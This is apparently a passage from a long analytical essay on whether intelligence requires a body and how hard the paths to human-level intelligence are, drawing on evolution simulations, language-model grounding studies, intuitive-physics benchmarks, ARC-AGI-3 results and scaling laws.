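A body could also be necessary for a lineage but not for an individual. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* that infants under one already know that an object continues to exist when out of sight. They have had little practice handling objects by then. They may have learned this by watching, or evolution may have prepared their brains for it over millions of generations of ancestors with bodies. If evolution prepared them, a finished brain might work well without a body even though it could never have evolved without one.

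### Meaning, physics and feedback

One argument that intelligence needs a body concerns how words get their meaning. A dictionary explains words with other words, so someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese dictionary could look up definitions forever without learning what any word refers to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 and called the difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Proponents of embodiment say people avoid this problem by connecting some words to things they have seen, touched and done.

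Another argument concerns intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects move, fall and block one another. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* discusses a proposal that neural networks need internal models of intuitive physics, among other things, to learn to generalize quickly. People may also use this sense in engineering and parts of mathematics, so a mind without it might struggle even with work that involves no moving objects.

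A body also lets a learner run experiments. Someone who hears a rooster crow before every sunrise can't tell from listening alone whether the crowing causes the sunrise, but could find out by keeping the rooster quiet one morning. *Active Inference for Learning and Development in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents* describes the lack of a body to support such self-directed learning as a major limitation of mainstream machine learning.

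Opponents reply that a system can get the same knowledge from text, images and video. People have written a great deal about how things look, feel and behave. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) argues that if language encodes bodily experience, that experience should be recoverable from patterns in word use. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with limited vision thought about colours much as sighted people do. Language can apparently make up partly for a missing sense, though these people still had their other senses and a body.

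A learner can also run experiments without a body. A program that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages is acting and observing the results, though not in a physical world. This is a good answer to the argument from feedback but a weaker one to the argument from intuitive physics, because error messages contain little information about how a cup falls.

### How a need for bodies changes the number of paths

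Let e be the share of environments in which the evolving systems have bodies. Let p₁ be the chance that such an environment has a complete path to human-level intelligence, and p₀ the same chance for an environment without bodies. Then

share of environments with a path = e × p₁ + (1 − e) × p₀

If a body is necessary in principle, p₀ is zero. If it is necessary in practice, p₀ is close to zero. If a body merely helps, p₀ is lower than p₁ but still large enough to matter.

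For example, suppose that one environment in ten has bodies, and that p₁ and p₀ are both 1%. If we then learn that a body is necessary but leave p₁ at 1%, the share of environments with a path falls from 1% to 0.1%. It would fall further if most simulated bodies and worlds were too crude. A world of rigid blocks might be too crude if intelligence depends on handling soft, breakable or unfamiliar things. If only one embodied environment in a hundred had the right features, the share would be 0.001%.

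However, the physical world may also be unusually good at rewarding small gains. An animal that sees slightly farther, remembers slightly longer or predicts its prey slightly better may get slightly more food. In the earlier toy calculation, an environment that rewarded each of 20 gains with probability 0.7 had a 0.08% chance of rewarding them all. If an embodied environment rewarded each with probability 0.88, its chance would be 7.8%, nearly a hundred times as high. Even if only one environment in a hundred were embodied, those environments would then contain about half of all complete paths. With a probability of 0.95 per gain, they would contain over 80%.

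So the more an embodied world helps, the less it matters whether environments without bodies can work at all. MTAIR's arrow from embodiment to the hard paths hypothesis is right if learning that bodies are necessary lowers p₀ and leaves p₁ unchanged. The effect would be weaker, or even the opposite, if learning this also raised p₁. That could happen if we learned that bodies are necessary because physical tasks reward a long series of gains that nothing else rewards.

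But environments without bodies can also reward small gains. In Avida, for example, populations often evolved the hardest function when simpler ones also earned energy. Similarly, a system that predicts text improves a little when it learns which letters are common, again when it learns words, and again when it learns grammar and facts. Text is therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that only physical worlds are complex enough, although humans have to write it.

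### Do easy gains make a body less necessary?

The link MTAIR draws from easy gains in intelligence to embodiment depends mainly on whether minds can be ranked by general intelligence. A body should matter less if they can be ranked this way than if they can't.

Being able to rank minds by intelligence does not show that they could have developed without bodies. A doctor can rank people by general fitness, even though nobody gets fit without exercise. Similarly, a general mental ability might develop only in creatures that act in a physical world. Intelligence test results can't rule this out, because everyone who has taken a test had a body.

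The other half of the reasoning also has a gap, because if abilities are separate, a body might be necessary for only some of them. A population without bodies might become good at algebra, law and programming and lack only the skills that involve physical objects. Whether it had reached the human level would depend on how much of human cognitive work involves such objects.

A more basic problem is that the evidence from hominin skulls, tool-making crows, large-brained guppies and fast-learning flies all concerns animals with bodies. Small gains could be easy for them and nearly impossible for anything without a body, so we can learn little from this evidence about whether a body is necessary.

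Whether easy gains in intelligence are evidence that it can evolve without a body also depends on why they are easy. If they are easy because they bring large advantages in the physical world, we have no reason to expect the same advantages elsewhere. But if they are easy because many different changes would produce them, some of those changes may work without a body. Suppose each way of making a gain has a 30% chance of working without a body, independently of the others, and a population needs 20 gains.

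| Ways of making each gain | Chance that all 20 gains are possible without a body |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 56% |

The table supports MTAIR's arrow for gains that can be made in many different ways, but it exaggerates the effect if those ways share a requirement. All ten might rely on the feedback an animal gets from handling objects, and then ten ways would be no better than one. The arrow probably points in the right direction, but it seems much too weak to settle whether intelligence needs a body.

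### Evolving bodies that learn faster

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), Gupta, Savarese and colleagues evolved simulated creatures to study how bodies affect learning. Each creature had a round head and at most ten jointed limbs. A run started with 576 different bodies, and each creature learned to control its body through reinforcement learning over 5 million interactions with its environment. Its fitness was the reward it was earning at the end of that time.

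The program then repeatedly picked four creatures at random, gave the fittest of them a child with a slightly altered body, and removed the oldest creature in the population. The child inherited only its parent's body. Its neural network started from random settings, so it had to learn to move from scratch. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations, which took 1,152 processors less than 16 hours.

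The researchers ran evolution three times in each of three environments. In the first, the creatures had to cross flat ground. In the second, the ground had hills, steps and rubble. In the third and hardest, they also had to push a box across such ground to a target. Average fitness roughly tripled in the first two environments and doubled in the third.

The researchers took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained each from scratch on eight new tasks, such as patrolling, climbing a slope and moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. With a fifth of the usual training, bodies from both harder environments beat those from flat ground on all eight.

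Learning also became faster. In the lineages of the 100 best final creatures, the average time needed to reach a fixed standard halved within ten generations, even though selection rewarded only performance at the end of training. This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which selection changes what descendants inherit so that they learn earlier in life what their ancestors learned late. Gupta and colleagues think learning sped up because bodies became more stable and used less energy, which made them easier to control.

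Harder environments produced better bodies. One proposed explanation is that the creatures had to master more subtasks in the same time, which may have strengthened selection for useful traits. This gives some support to the idea that selection favors many small gains in a rich physical world. Ten generations were enough for a large improvement, and the population did not get stuck in any of the three environments.

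Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021), an article from the institute that one of the researchers co-directs, goes further, saying the findings suggest that embodiment is key to the evolution of intelligence. The experiment can't show this, because every creature in it had a body. The brain's learning method never evolved, and all the test tasks involved moving around or pushing things. A stable body may even reduce the need for a clever brain by doing work the brain would otherwise have to do. To test whether bodies are necessary, researchers would have to evolve populations with and without bodies, using the same amount of computation for each, and compare them on tasks new to both.

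### What models learn about senses and movement

Language models offer a partial test of whether text can replace bodily experience. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on 18 qualities, using the same questions that people had answered. The qualities included how exciting a word is and how strongly one experiences what the word refers to through a sense such as smell, or through moving a body part such as the hand.

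People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on qualities that didn't directly involve the senses or movement. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 was trained only on text. GPT-4's ratings improved most on the qualities that people associate with vision, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. Touch was one of these qualities, although neither model has a sense of touch. This supports the view that training on several kinds of data can partly replace having a body. However, GPT-4 may have improved for other reasons too, and in the equivalent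 comparison between Google's models, the association accounted for only 26% of the variation.

These models are now several generations old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, the models listed four properties or situations for each of 293 nouns, and the researchers compared the kinds of answer with people's. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

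The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked the models directly. The models rated 751 nouns for qualities such as colour, touch and emotion. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of this information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely.

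These studies measure how closely models resemble people, not how capable they are. A judge or a machine could reason well about justice despite having unusual associations with it. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models can form concepts from language alone, and that these concepts predict human judgments and align with patterns of brain activity. Text clearly carries a lot of information about bodily experience, though apparently less about movement than about most other things. Nobody has shown that human-level intelligence requires the information that text lacks.

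### Tests of intuitive physics

Psychologists test an infant's grasp of physics by showing it a possible event and a matching impossible one, such as a ball rolling through a brick, and checking which surprises it more. Researchers test video models in much the same way. If a model predicts what comes next in a video, they measure surprise by the size of its prediction error.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of an existing test of this kind. Its 1,416 videos have realistic lighting and backgrounds, and objects pass out of view because something hides them or the camera moves. Each impossible event breaks one of four rules: objects continue to exist, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. The researchers tested two video models, V-JEPA and Cosmos, and asked Gemini, a multimodal language model, whether each event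 was plausible. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
| People | – | 96% |

V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the original test was therefore a poor guide to how it would do in more realistic scenes. If anything, the scores are too generous, since Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from several settings. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from these results how well the strongest current models would do.

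Su and colleagues tested whether the kind of video makes a difference. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of recordings from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on about 3,700 times as much video, scored 52% in their evaluation. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn physics by connecting what they see with how they move, which a model can't do from video alone. But 472 hours is far less than a child sees in its first years, and the training method could also be at fault, so the experiment can't show that watching is insufficient.

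Even a correct answer doesn't always reflect an understanding of physics. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured surprise at the exact place and time where an event became impossible. They trained another V-JEPA model on recordings from children's head cameras and tested an early version of it on 150 pairs of videos. The model got 66 pairs right when judged by its total surprise. In 19 of those 66, its surprise was no higher at the spot where the impossible event happened, so it got them right for some other reason. In 24 other pairs, the surprise at that spot was correct, but errors elsewhere in the picture hid it. The two measures agreed much more often by the end of training.

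Models do far better on textbook physics problems. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% on problems with diagrams in classical mechanics and electromagnetism. By contrast, the best of six models in *TriPhysBench* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged about 0.50 out of 1 for correct answers on problems that combine physical perception, knowledge and reasoning. For five of the six models, problems that depended on measurements were harder than those that depended on knowledge.

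A system without a body might compensate for its weaknesses by using a simulator. In *PhysMent* (2026), language models could run physics simulations to answer questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 66.7% with up to 20 steps. Most models scored below 40% on hard scenes that involved only one physical concept. *PhysMent* attributes this to imprecise use of the simulator over several steps rather than the difficulty of the concepts. If that is right, practice with tools might help such models more than a body would.

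### LeCun's position

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who helped develop V-JEPA, is a prominent critic of the idea that text alone is enough. Xu and Cai cite a 2022 proposal of his among works that treat knowledge of physical regularities as a foundation for reasoning and prediction. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that he still does not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

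LeCun wants AI systems to learn an internal model of the world that they can use to predict events and plan actions, which is not quite the same as claiming that intelligence needs a body. V-JEPA, a model from his research, learns from recorded video without acting on anything. His research is closer to the view that the right data can be enough for a system to learn without a body.

Defenders of language models can reply that training on video has not solved the problem either. On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 scored only about two percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, despite training on more than a million hours of video. Meanwhile, language models have become excellent at textbook physics and much other intellectual work without LeCun's kind of training. Perhaps they can reach human level in most cognitive work through symbols and tools while remaining poor at a few things infants find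 easy.

LeCun's supporters could answer that a textbook problem specifies which objects matter, whereas someone in a real workshop has to work that out. The results from *TriPhysBench* fit this answer. But none of these tests compared a learner that controls a body with a similar learner that only watches, so they can't show whether acting would supply what video lacks. They provide stronger evidence that physical understanding is hard to get from current data and methods than they do that it requires a body.

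### Knowledge from other people's bodies

If a system reached human-level intelligence from text, images and video alone, it would prove that a mind at that level doesn't need its own body. But the system would still have relied on people with bodies, who wrote the text and chose what to film. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the training text encodes the results of human sensory and social experience, so a model can use that experience without having had it.

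The difference matters when counting the paths from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence. Human text exists only where such intelligence has already evolved, so it can't be part of the first path on any planet. A simulation that started with simple nervous systems would also have no such text unless the programmer supplied it. A programmer who only wants a human-level system may not care about the difference, since human text already exists and MTAIR's model allows a dataset to take the place of an environment.

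Success with human data therefore can't show that a population could evolve human-level intelligence without bodies or human records. Avida's digital organisms had neither, and the hardest function they evolved was comparing two strings of binary digits, though the researchers rewarded nothing harder.

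## What trained AI systems show about hard paths

Avida's organisms evolved without human data and stayed narrow. The AI systems with the broadest abilities are neural networks, which are produced by a different process called training. A program measures the network's error, called the loss, on some examples. It then calculates how to change each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the loss, makes those changes and repeats. This method, gradient descent, doesn't depend on random mutations to find improvements. But like natural selection, it can't look ahead, so it follows whichever small changes bring an immediate improvement.

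### Ngo's two questions

In his 2020 post, Ngo asked how far general intelligence would outperform narrow skill in a given training environment or dataset, and how straightforward the path to general intelligence would be. He assumed a network that could in principle hold a generally intelligent system. He pictured a loss landscape, which is like a fitness landscape turned upside down, so the best designs are at the lowest points. The first question is how low the generally intelligent systems lie. The second is whether the slope usually leads towards them, and how deep the other valleys are.

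A perfect training method would find the lowest point on any landscape, so the second question matters only because real methods are imperfect. Ngo assumed a method similar to gradient descent. He also assumed that networks would start with little built-in knowledge, so their abilities would come mostly from the environment.

Ngo's main evidence was the narrowness of the systems that had mastered chess, Go and StarCraft, games that people had expected to require general intelligence. His explanation is that networks become good at exactly what their feedback rewards. A large network can even memorize random answers. The loss measures performance on particular tasks, so developers have no principled way to reward a network for coping with tasks unlike any in its training. They can add more tasks, but never anything close to the full range that people can learn. They can also use regularization,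 which discourages a network from fitting its examples too closely. Ngo expected this to help, but nobody knew whether it could produce the kind of breadth that lets people do mathematics, which they never evolved to do. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* later started from the same observation, that several "grand challenges" had been solved by systems far less general than people expected.

Board games are weaker evidence for hard paths than they seem, because the answer to Ngo's first question is probably no. A network trained on law and cookery as well as Go would probably play Go worse than a network of the same size trained only on Go, so the narrow systems may have been the best ones for the task. If so, the games show that some impressive tasks don't reward general intelligence, which makes suitable environments rarer, but not that training gets stuck in narrow skills where general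 intelligence would do better.

### Special features of human ancestry

Nobody designed the human ancestral environment to produce general intelligence, so our existence looks like evidence for easy paths. Ngo objected that this evidence is subject to an observation selection effect. He thought humans might still be strong evidence if a careful look at our ancestors' lives turned up nothing special, but he could list many things that may have helped: large groups, cooked meat, coordination in hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, the benefits of noticing when others break norms, dexterous fingers, control of the voice, and sharp senses. If general intelligence needed all of these at once, a programmer would find it hard to design an environment that produces it, especially since biologists may not know all the factors.

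Ngo then proposed a thought experiment in which any given animal species gets as many neurons as a human, in a brain that is no larger or heavier than before and needs no energy. The species' body stays the same, and only its brain's structure and contents evolve for about a hundred million years, with no humans around. The more common suitable environments are, the more species should become generally intelligent.

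He expected nearly all of them to evolve some new narrow skills, but thought most would never manage advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary for selection to favour communication. Even social species lack a rudimentary language, which suggests language isn't worth much to them. Others couldn't use complex tools, or would soon exploit other animals so successfully that more intelligence would bring no further benefit.

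The thought experiment separates the benefit of intelligence from the drawbacks of a large brain. However, its result is Ngo's guess about what would happen, and keeping the bodies fixed makes failure more likely than it would be in nature or in a simulation, where hands could evolve too. Pilot whales are the closest real case because they may have more neocortical neurons than people, but they have to supply those neurons with energy and may use them less efficiently.

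Even if many species could evolve human-level intelligence, that wouldn't settle whether AI training would produce it. Ngo pointed out that if chimpanzees evolved it, the reason might be something rare that they share with humans. For example, sexual selection is ancient and might be essential, or the small storage capacity of DNA might keep brains from filling up with narrow tricks. A training environment would have neither sexual selection nor this storage limit by default.

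Ngo claimed that elephants *wouldn't* reach human-level intelligence. He was correcting a commenter who had summarized his argument as being that elephants *haven't* reached it, despite being long-lived, social and able to handle objects. Ngo's view was that this is only slight evidence, because if elephants had got there first, they would now be wondering why primates had not.

### The replies

In a comment on Ngo's post, Gwern Branwen, a writer known for his essays on the effects of scale in AI, denied that environments were holding the field back. He pointed out that nobody had failed to solve Go for lack of a Go simulator. Learning systems still played some Atari games badly, and having more of the games would not have helped. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year, had not gone through all of its training text even once.

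Ngo answered that better environments could still speed up progress towards general intelligence, even if existing ones remain unsolved. As a test, he asked whether researchers would know what to do with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computation if they suddenly had them. He admitted that his claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the coming decades.

Developers have since run part of this test. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and by Epoch AI's estimate Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as many. Companies had no trouble using the extra computation. At first they mostly trained on more text, and later they added tasks with checkable answers. Ngo had suggested something similar to these tasks in 2020, when he proposed labeling GPT-3's training text to show what counts as good reasoning.

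The researcher Steven Byrnes raised a different objection. Language posed a chicken-and-egg problem for evolution, since speakers and listeners need each other. Technology poses a similar problem, since the abilities needed to build a technological society may not be an advantage until that society exists. An AI trained on human language faces neither problem. Byrnes thought GPT-3 showed that such training was already enough to produce many human-like concepts. Ngo agreed about the chicken-and-egg problem and edited his post, but he doubted that text alone would teach a network to reason.

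Before GPT-3, hard paths were one of the main reasons the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected general AI later than other deep learning researchers did. GPT-3's generality made him think that designing the environment might not be so hard, and he moved his forecast earlier. Ngo agreed, taking GPT-3 as evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

Byrnes and Ngo still disagreed about what GPT-3 lacked. Byrnes thought that its architecture, the transformer, could not support reasoning, and that a better architecture trained on the same text would learn to reason. Ngo thought that if transformers trained to predict text couldn't reason, it was probably because predicting text doesn't require reasoning. Shah broadly shared Ngo's view, but warned that nobody yet knew whether a larger GPT-3 could reason.

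### From text to reasoning

Later developments favour Ngo's side of that dispute. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models without a separate reasoning stage still do badly on these puzzles, although people solve one in about 30 seconds. Years of training with more text and computation had made such models far broader without giving them this ability.

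Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published one such experiment. The company took a transformer that had already learned from text and rewarded it for correct answers, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% after this change in its training environment, with no change to its architecture.

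The order of the stages matters, for much the same reason that populations in Avida never evolved the hardest function without rewards for simpler ones. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps. A model trained on text that gets each step right 70% of the time will succeed about once in 1,250 attempts, which is often enough for rewards to have an effect. An untrained network that got each step right 1% of the time would succeed once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Learning from text first is therefore a kind of curriculum, which some researchers had argued general intelligence would need.

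In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved correspondingly at other tasks. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods on the same problems. Rewarding correct answers produced gains that carried over well to other subjects, while training the model to copy worked solutions often made it forget things it could already do. This supports Ngo's caveat that a path depends on the method as well as the environment.

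According to the ARC Prize Foundation, reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and correctness in that field can be measured exactly. The foundation concluded that a model's ability to reason is tied to its knowledge in a way that a person's is not. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* similarly argues that unbounded progress is possible only on tasks that are easy to verify. Training an AI to run a company, for example, might mean waiting years for each result, and even then it would be unclear which decisions had helped.

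This limit is a version of the hard paths hypothesis, but milder than the one Ngo described in 2020. He feared that developers might need thousands or millions of example theories to teach an AI to produce new ones. Progress has been faster than he feared, at least in mathematics, where proofs can be checked. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved a longstanding open problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, and finished the game *Pokémon FireRed*.

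### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, is a more direct test of whether abilities carry over. It consists of small turn-based games, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols, on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and doesn't know the goal. Each game has at least six levels. Random moves sometimes win the first level, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time.

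People in the foundation's tests could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, treated the gap between AI performance on puzzles and on interactive tasks as a sign that even systems that reason well can't learn on their own, but that conclusion was out of date six months later.

The new scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* give these results.

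| Model | Harness | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, high reasoning effort | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, no reasoning effort | 96.7% | – |

Only the first two rows show progress from one model to the next. TNW admits that its earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different tests. Some of Sol's apparent failure to learn was a memory problem. OpenAI had already found in July that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. With those changes, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

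The Provider Adapter may be the fairer comparison with people if we want to know whether the ability exists at all, because people keep their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and that it summarized unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model a meaningful step change in both solving new environments and learning to do so efficiently.

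However, the games are new to the model only if its training contained nothing very similar. The foundation had warned that a developer could generate millions of tasks resembling a public test and train on them until a model hardly needed to adapt. It believed this had happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' standard colour code without being told it. Astra's 96.7% with no reasoning effort could come from a lot of practice on similar games, or from general skill, since the model can still learn from the moves it remembers. Either way, the result counts against a strong form of the hard paths hypothesis, in which systems trained on available data never get beyond the particular tasks they practised. It would be much stronger evidence if the developer could show that the training included no games of this kind.

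### What it takes to build environments

Developers now put a lot of effort into environments. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on them over the following year. Branwen's *‘RL scaling’ directory* lists an article about start-ups that build copies of Amazon and Gmail so that AI agents can practise using them.

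Spending on training environments is a poor measure of how hard it is to find a path. Suppose one attempt at a programming task costs a dollar in computation and a model makes a thousand attempts. The developer spends $1,000 training on that task, so it makes sense to spend a similar amount on designing it well. Budgets for environments should therefore grow with the size of training runs, even if suitable environments are plentiful.

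Developers' spending on training tasks is more informative. They pay for separate tasks in many fields, which suggests that practice in one field often carries over too weakly to replace practice in another. If one good environment led to general intelligence, they could stop after building it. But a company may simply find it quicker to train a skill directly than to wait for it to emerge from other training.

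The ARC Prize Foundation set up a studio and wrote its own engine to make its games, but its designers often found it harder to think of new games than to program them. To check that two games differed, they looked at whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that nobody could win the later levels by luck. A person can finish each game in minutes. Ngo's worry that researchers wouldn't know what to build applies better to designing games like these than to collecting text.

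Better environments could also speed up progress if poor ones have been holding models back. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* mostly dismisses the argument that better environments will push progress above its existing trend. That trend was already fast, and a naive extrapolation implied that within three years AI systems would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take professionals a month. If progress stays on trend, environments are one of several things that developers have to keep improving, and none of them stops progress.

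### Learning without human data

Self-play can provide a training environment with little design effort. A system that plays against copies of itself always faces an opponent about as good as it is, so the difficulty rises as the system improves. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* cites AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play, with no human games to learn from. Small gains were clearly available all the way past the human level. But self-play needs exact rules and a definite winner, and AlphaZero learned only the board games it practised.

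In 2021 DeepMind tried for more breadth by training agents on about 700,000 different games in simulated three-dimensional worlds, again without human examples. The agents could make a reasonable attempt at similar games they had not seen in training, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag, often by experimenting until something worked. In the discussion *DeepMind generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, one participant admitted that the agents didn't seem smart, but compared them to GPT-1, OpenAI's first small language model. He offered to bet that agents with brains ten times larger, trained for ten times as long in a richer world, would do decently at goals that required more advanced logic. Developers have since put far more computation into language models than into agents of this kind, so his prediction remains largely untested.

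Self-play has returned as a later stage of training for language models. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that invents its own programming problems, attempts them and checks the answers by running the code. The models' average scores in mathematics rose by about 11 or 15 percentage points, depending on the starting model, although they practised only programming. This is good evidence of transfer. It is less clear that the models learned from "zero" data, because each had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code.

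AlphaZero and DeepMind's agents learned without human examples, but their abilities stayed within games of one general kind. The models with really broad abilities were all first trained on human text. This pattern matters more for evolution than any one result.

### What success with human data shows

Gradient descent on human-made data has found a path to broad ability. Someone who doubted in 2019 that any available dataset would do this should have changed their mind. Suppose they had thought easy and hard paths equally likely. Suppose they also gave this result a 90% chance if paths were easy and a 40% chance if paths were hard, since researchers might search for and find one of the rare suitable environments. The result would then raise their probability for easy paths from 50% to 69%.

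The number of successful models adds little to this, because all their training text comes from one species and much of it from the same websites. Many companies have trained broad models with different designs and different selections of text, which suggests that the path is wide, but in terms of environments their successes are closer to one case than to a hundred. Related species raise the same problem, since they may owe their intelligence to a single lucky ancestor.

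For natural evolution, the factor should be close to 1, since the first path on any planet can't include human text. The text may also have supplied several of the things on Ngo's list. A model doesn't need a long childhood, a teacher or a large social group if its training data contains what millions of people learned from theirs. Another commenter on Ngo's post suggested that people's writing, art and sound preserve traces of the paths they have explored, which help later people who get stuck. He wondered whether the general part of human intelligence comes more from this environment than from the brain. If so, language models got the hardest part from human text, and we can't judge from their success how easily evolution could have produced it.

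Trained AI systems still provide some indirect evidence about how human intelligence evolved. A network with a fairly simple, repetitive structure can acquire a very wide range of abilities from the right data, which makes it less likely that human brains needed a separate, hard-to-evolve mechanism for each ability. A scaled-up primate brain with access to culture is therefore a more plausible explanation of human intelligence, though this doesn't help explain how culture or language began.

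A programmer who wants to evolve intelligence from simple beginnings would learn more from a network as large as today's best models, trained in rich simulated worlds with no human text, code or demonstrations. If it developed broad abilities, that would be strong evidence that the path to intelligence doesn't require human culture. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the worlds might have been too simple or the training too short.

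### Are gains from scale easy?

MTAIR's members also look to machine learning for clues about small gains in intelligence. If models improve smoothly as developers make them larger, such gains might be easy to find. But each gain requires much more computation than the one before.

In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured this for models that predict text. When developers divided extra computation well between larger models and more data, the loss followed approximately

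loss ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. About 10,000 times as much of this training raised scores on a mathematics competition from roughly 26% to 88% in OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3. The odds of a correct answer roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in training.

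An easy gain has to be both likely to arise and worth its drawbacks. Scaling meets the first condition well, since larger training runs very reliably produce lower loss. Whether it meets the second depends on who is paying. *Leon Lang's Shortform* separates several things people could mean when they say scaling has failed. The loss could stop falling along its expected line. It could keep falling while performance on useful tasks stayed the same. Or performance could improve so slowly that developers would do better to spend the money on something else, even though a path to further gains still existed.

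So far companies have kept paying for more computation. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for leading models has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year in recent years. At that rate, it grows tenfold every year and a half, so gains can arrive at a steady pace even if each needs ten times as much computation as the last. Steady progress over time therefore doesn't show that the gains are equally easy.

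Evolution's resources don't grow this way. Suppose the first gain took 5 × 10¹⁰ individuals, as calculated earlier for a mutation with a 1% advantage, and each later gain took ten times as many as the last. Even if 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth, that would be enough for only 30 gains. Either each gain was large or the number of individuals needed rose much less steeply. Hominin brains only tripled in size, and a language model with three times as many adjustable numbers is usually only modestly better. If brains are at all similar, something besides size must have contributed a lot to the difference between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, perhaps better organization or accumulated culture.

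Developers also find gains that don't depend on scale. The two settings that tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 required no new training, and Astra's better result also cost less. These gains were easy, though they may mostly have let the models use abilities they already had, and nobody knows how many more like them there are.

Smooth scaling does show that large networks seldom get stuck for good. Srivastava and colleagues' bypasses may be one reason, since a network with billions of adjustable numbers has many ways around an obstacle. Brains can vary in many ways too, but natural selection can't search those variations as efficiently. Gradient descent calculates a useful direction for every adjustable number at once, while an animal's reproductive success is a single, noisy result that reflects all its genes together. A path that is easy for gradient descent could therefore still be very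 slow for evolution.
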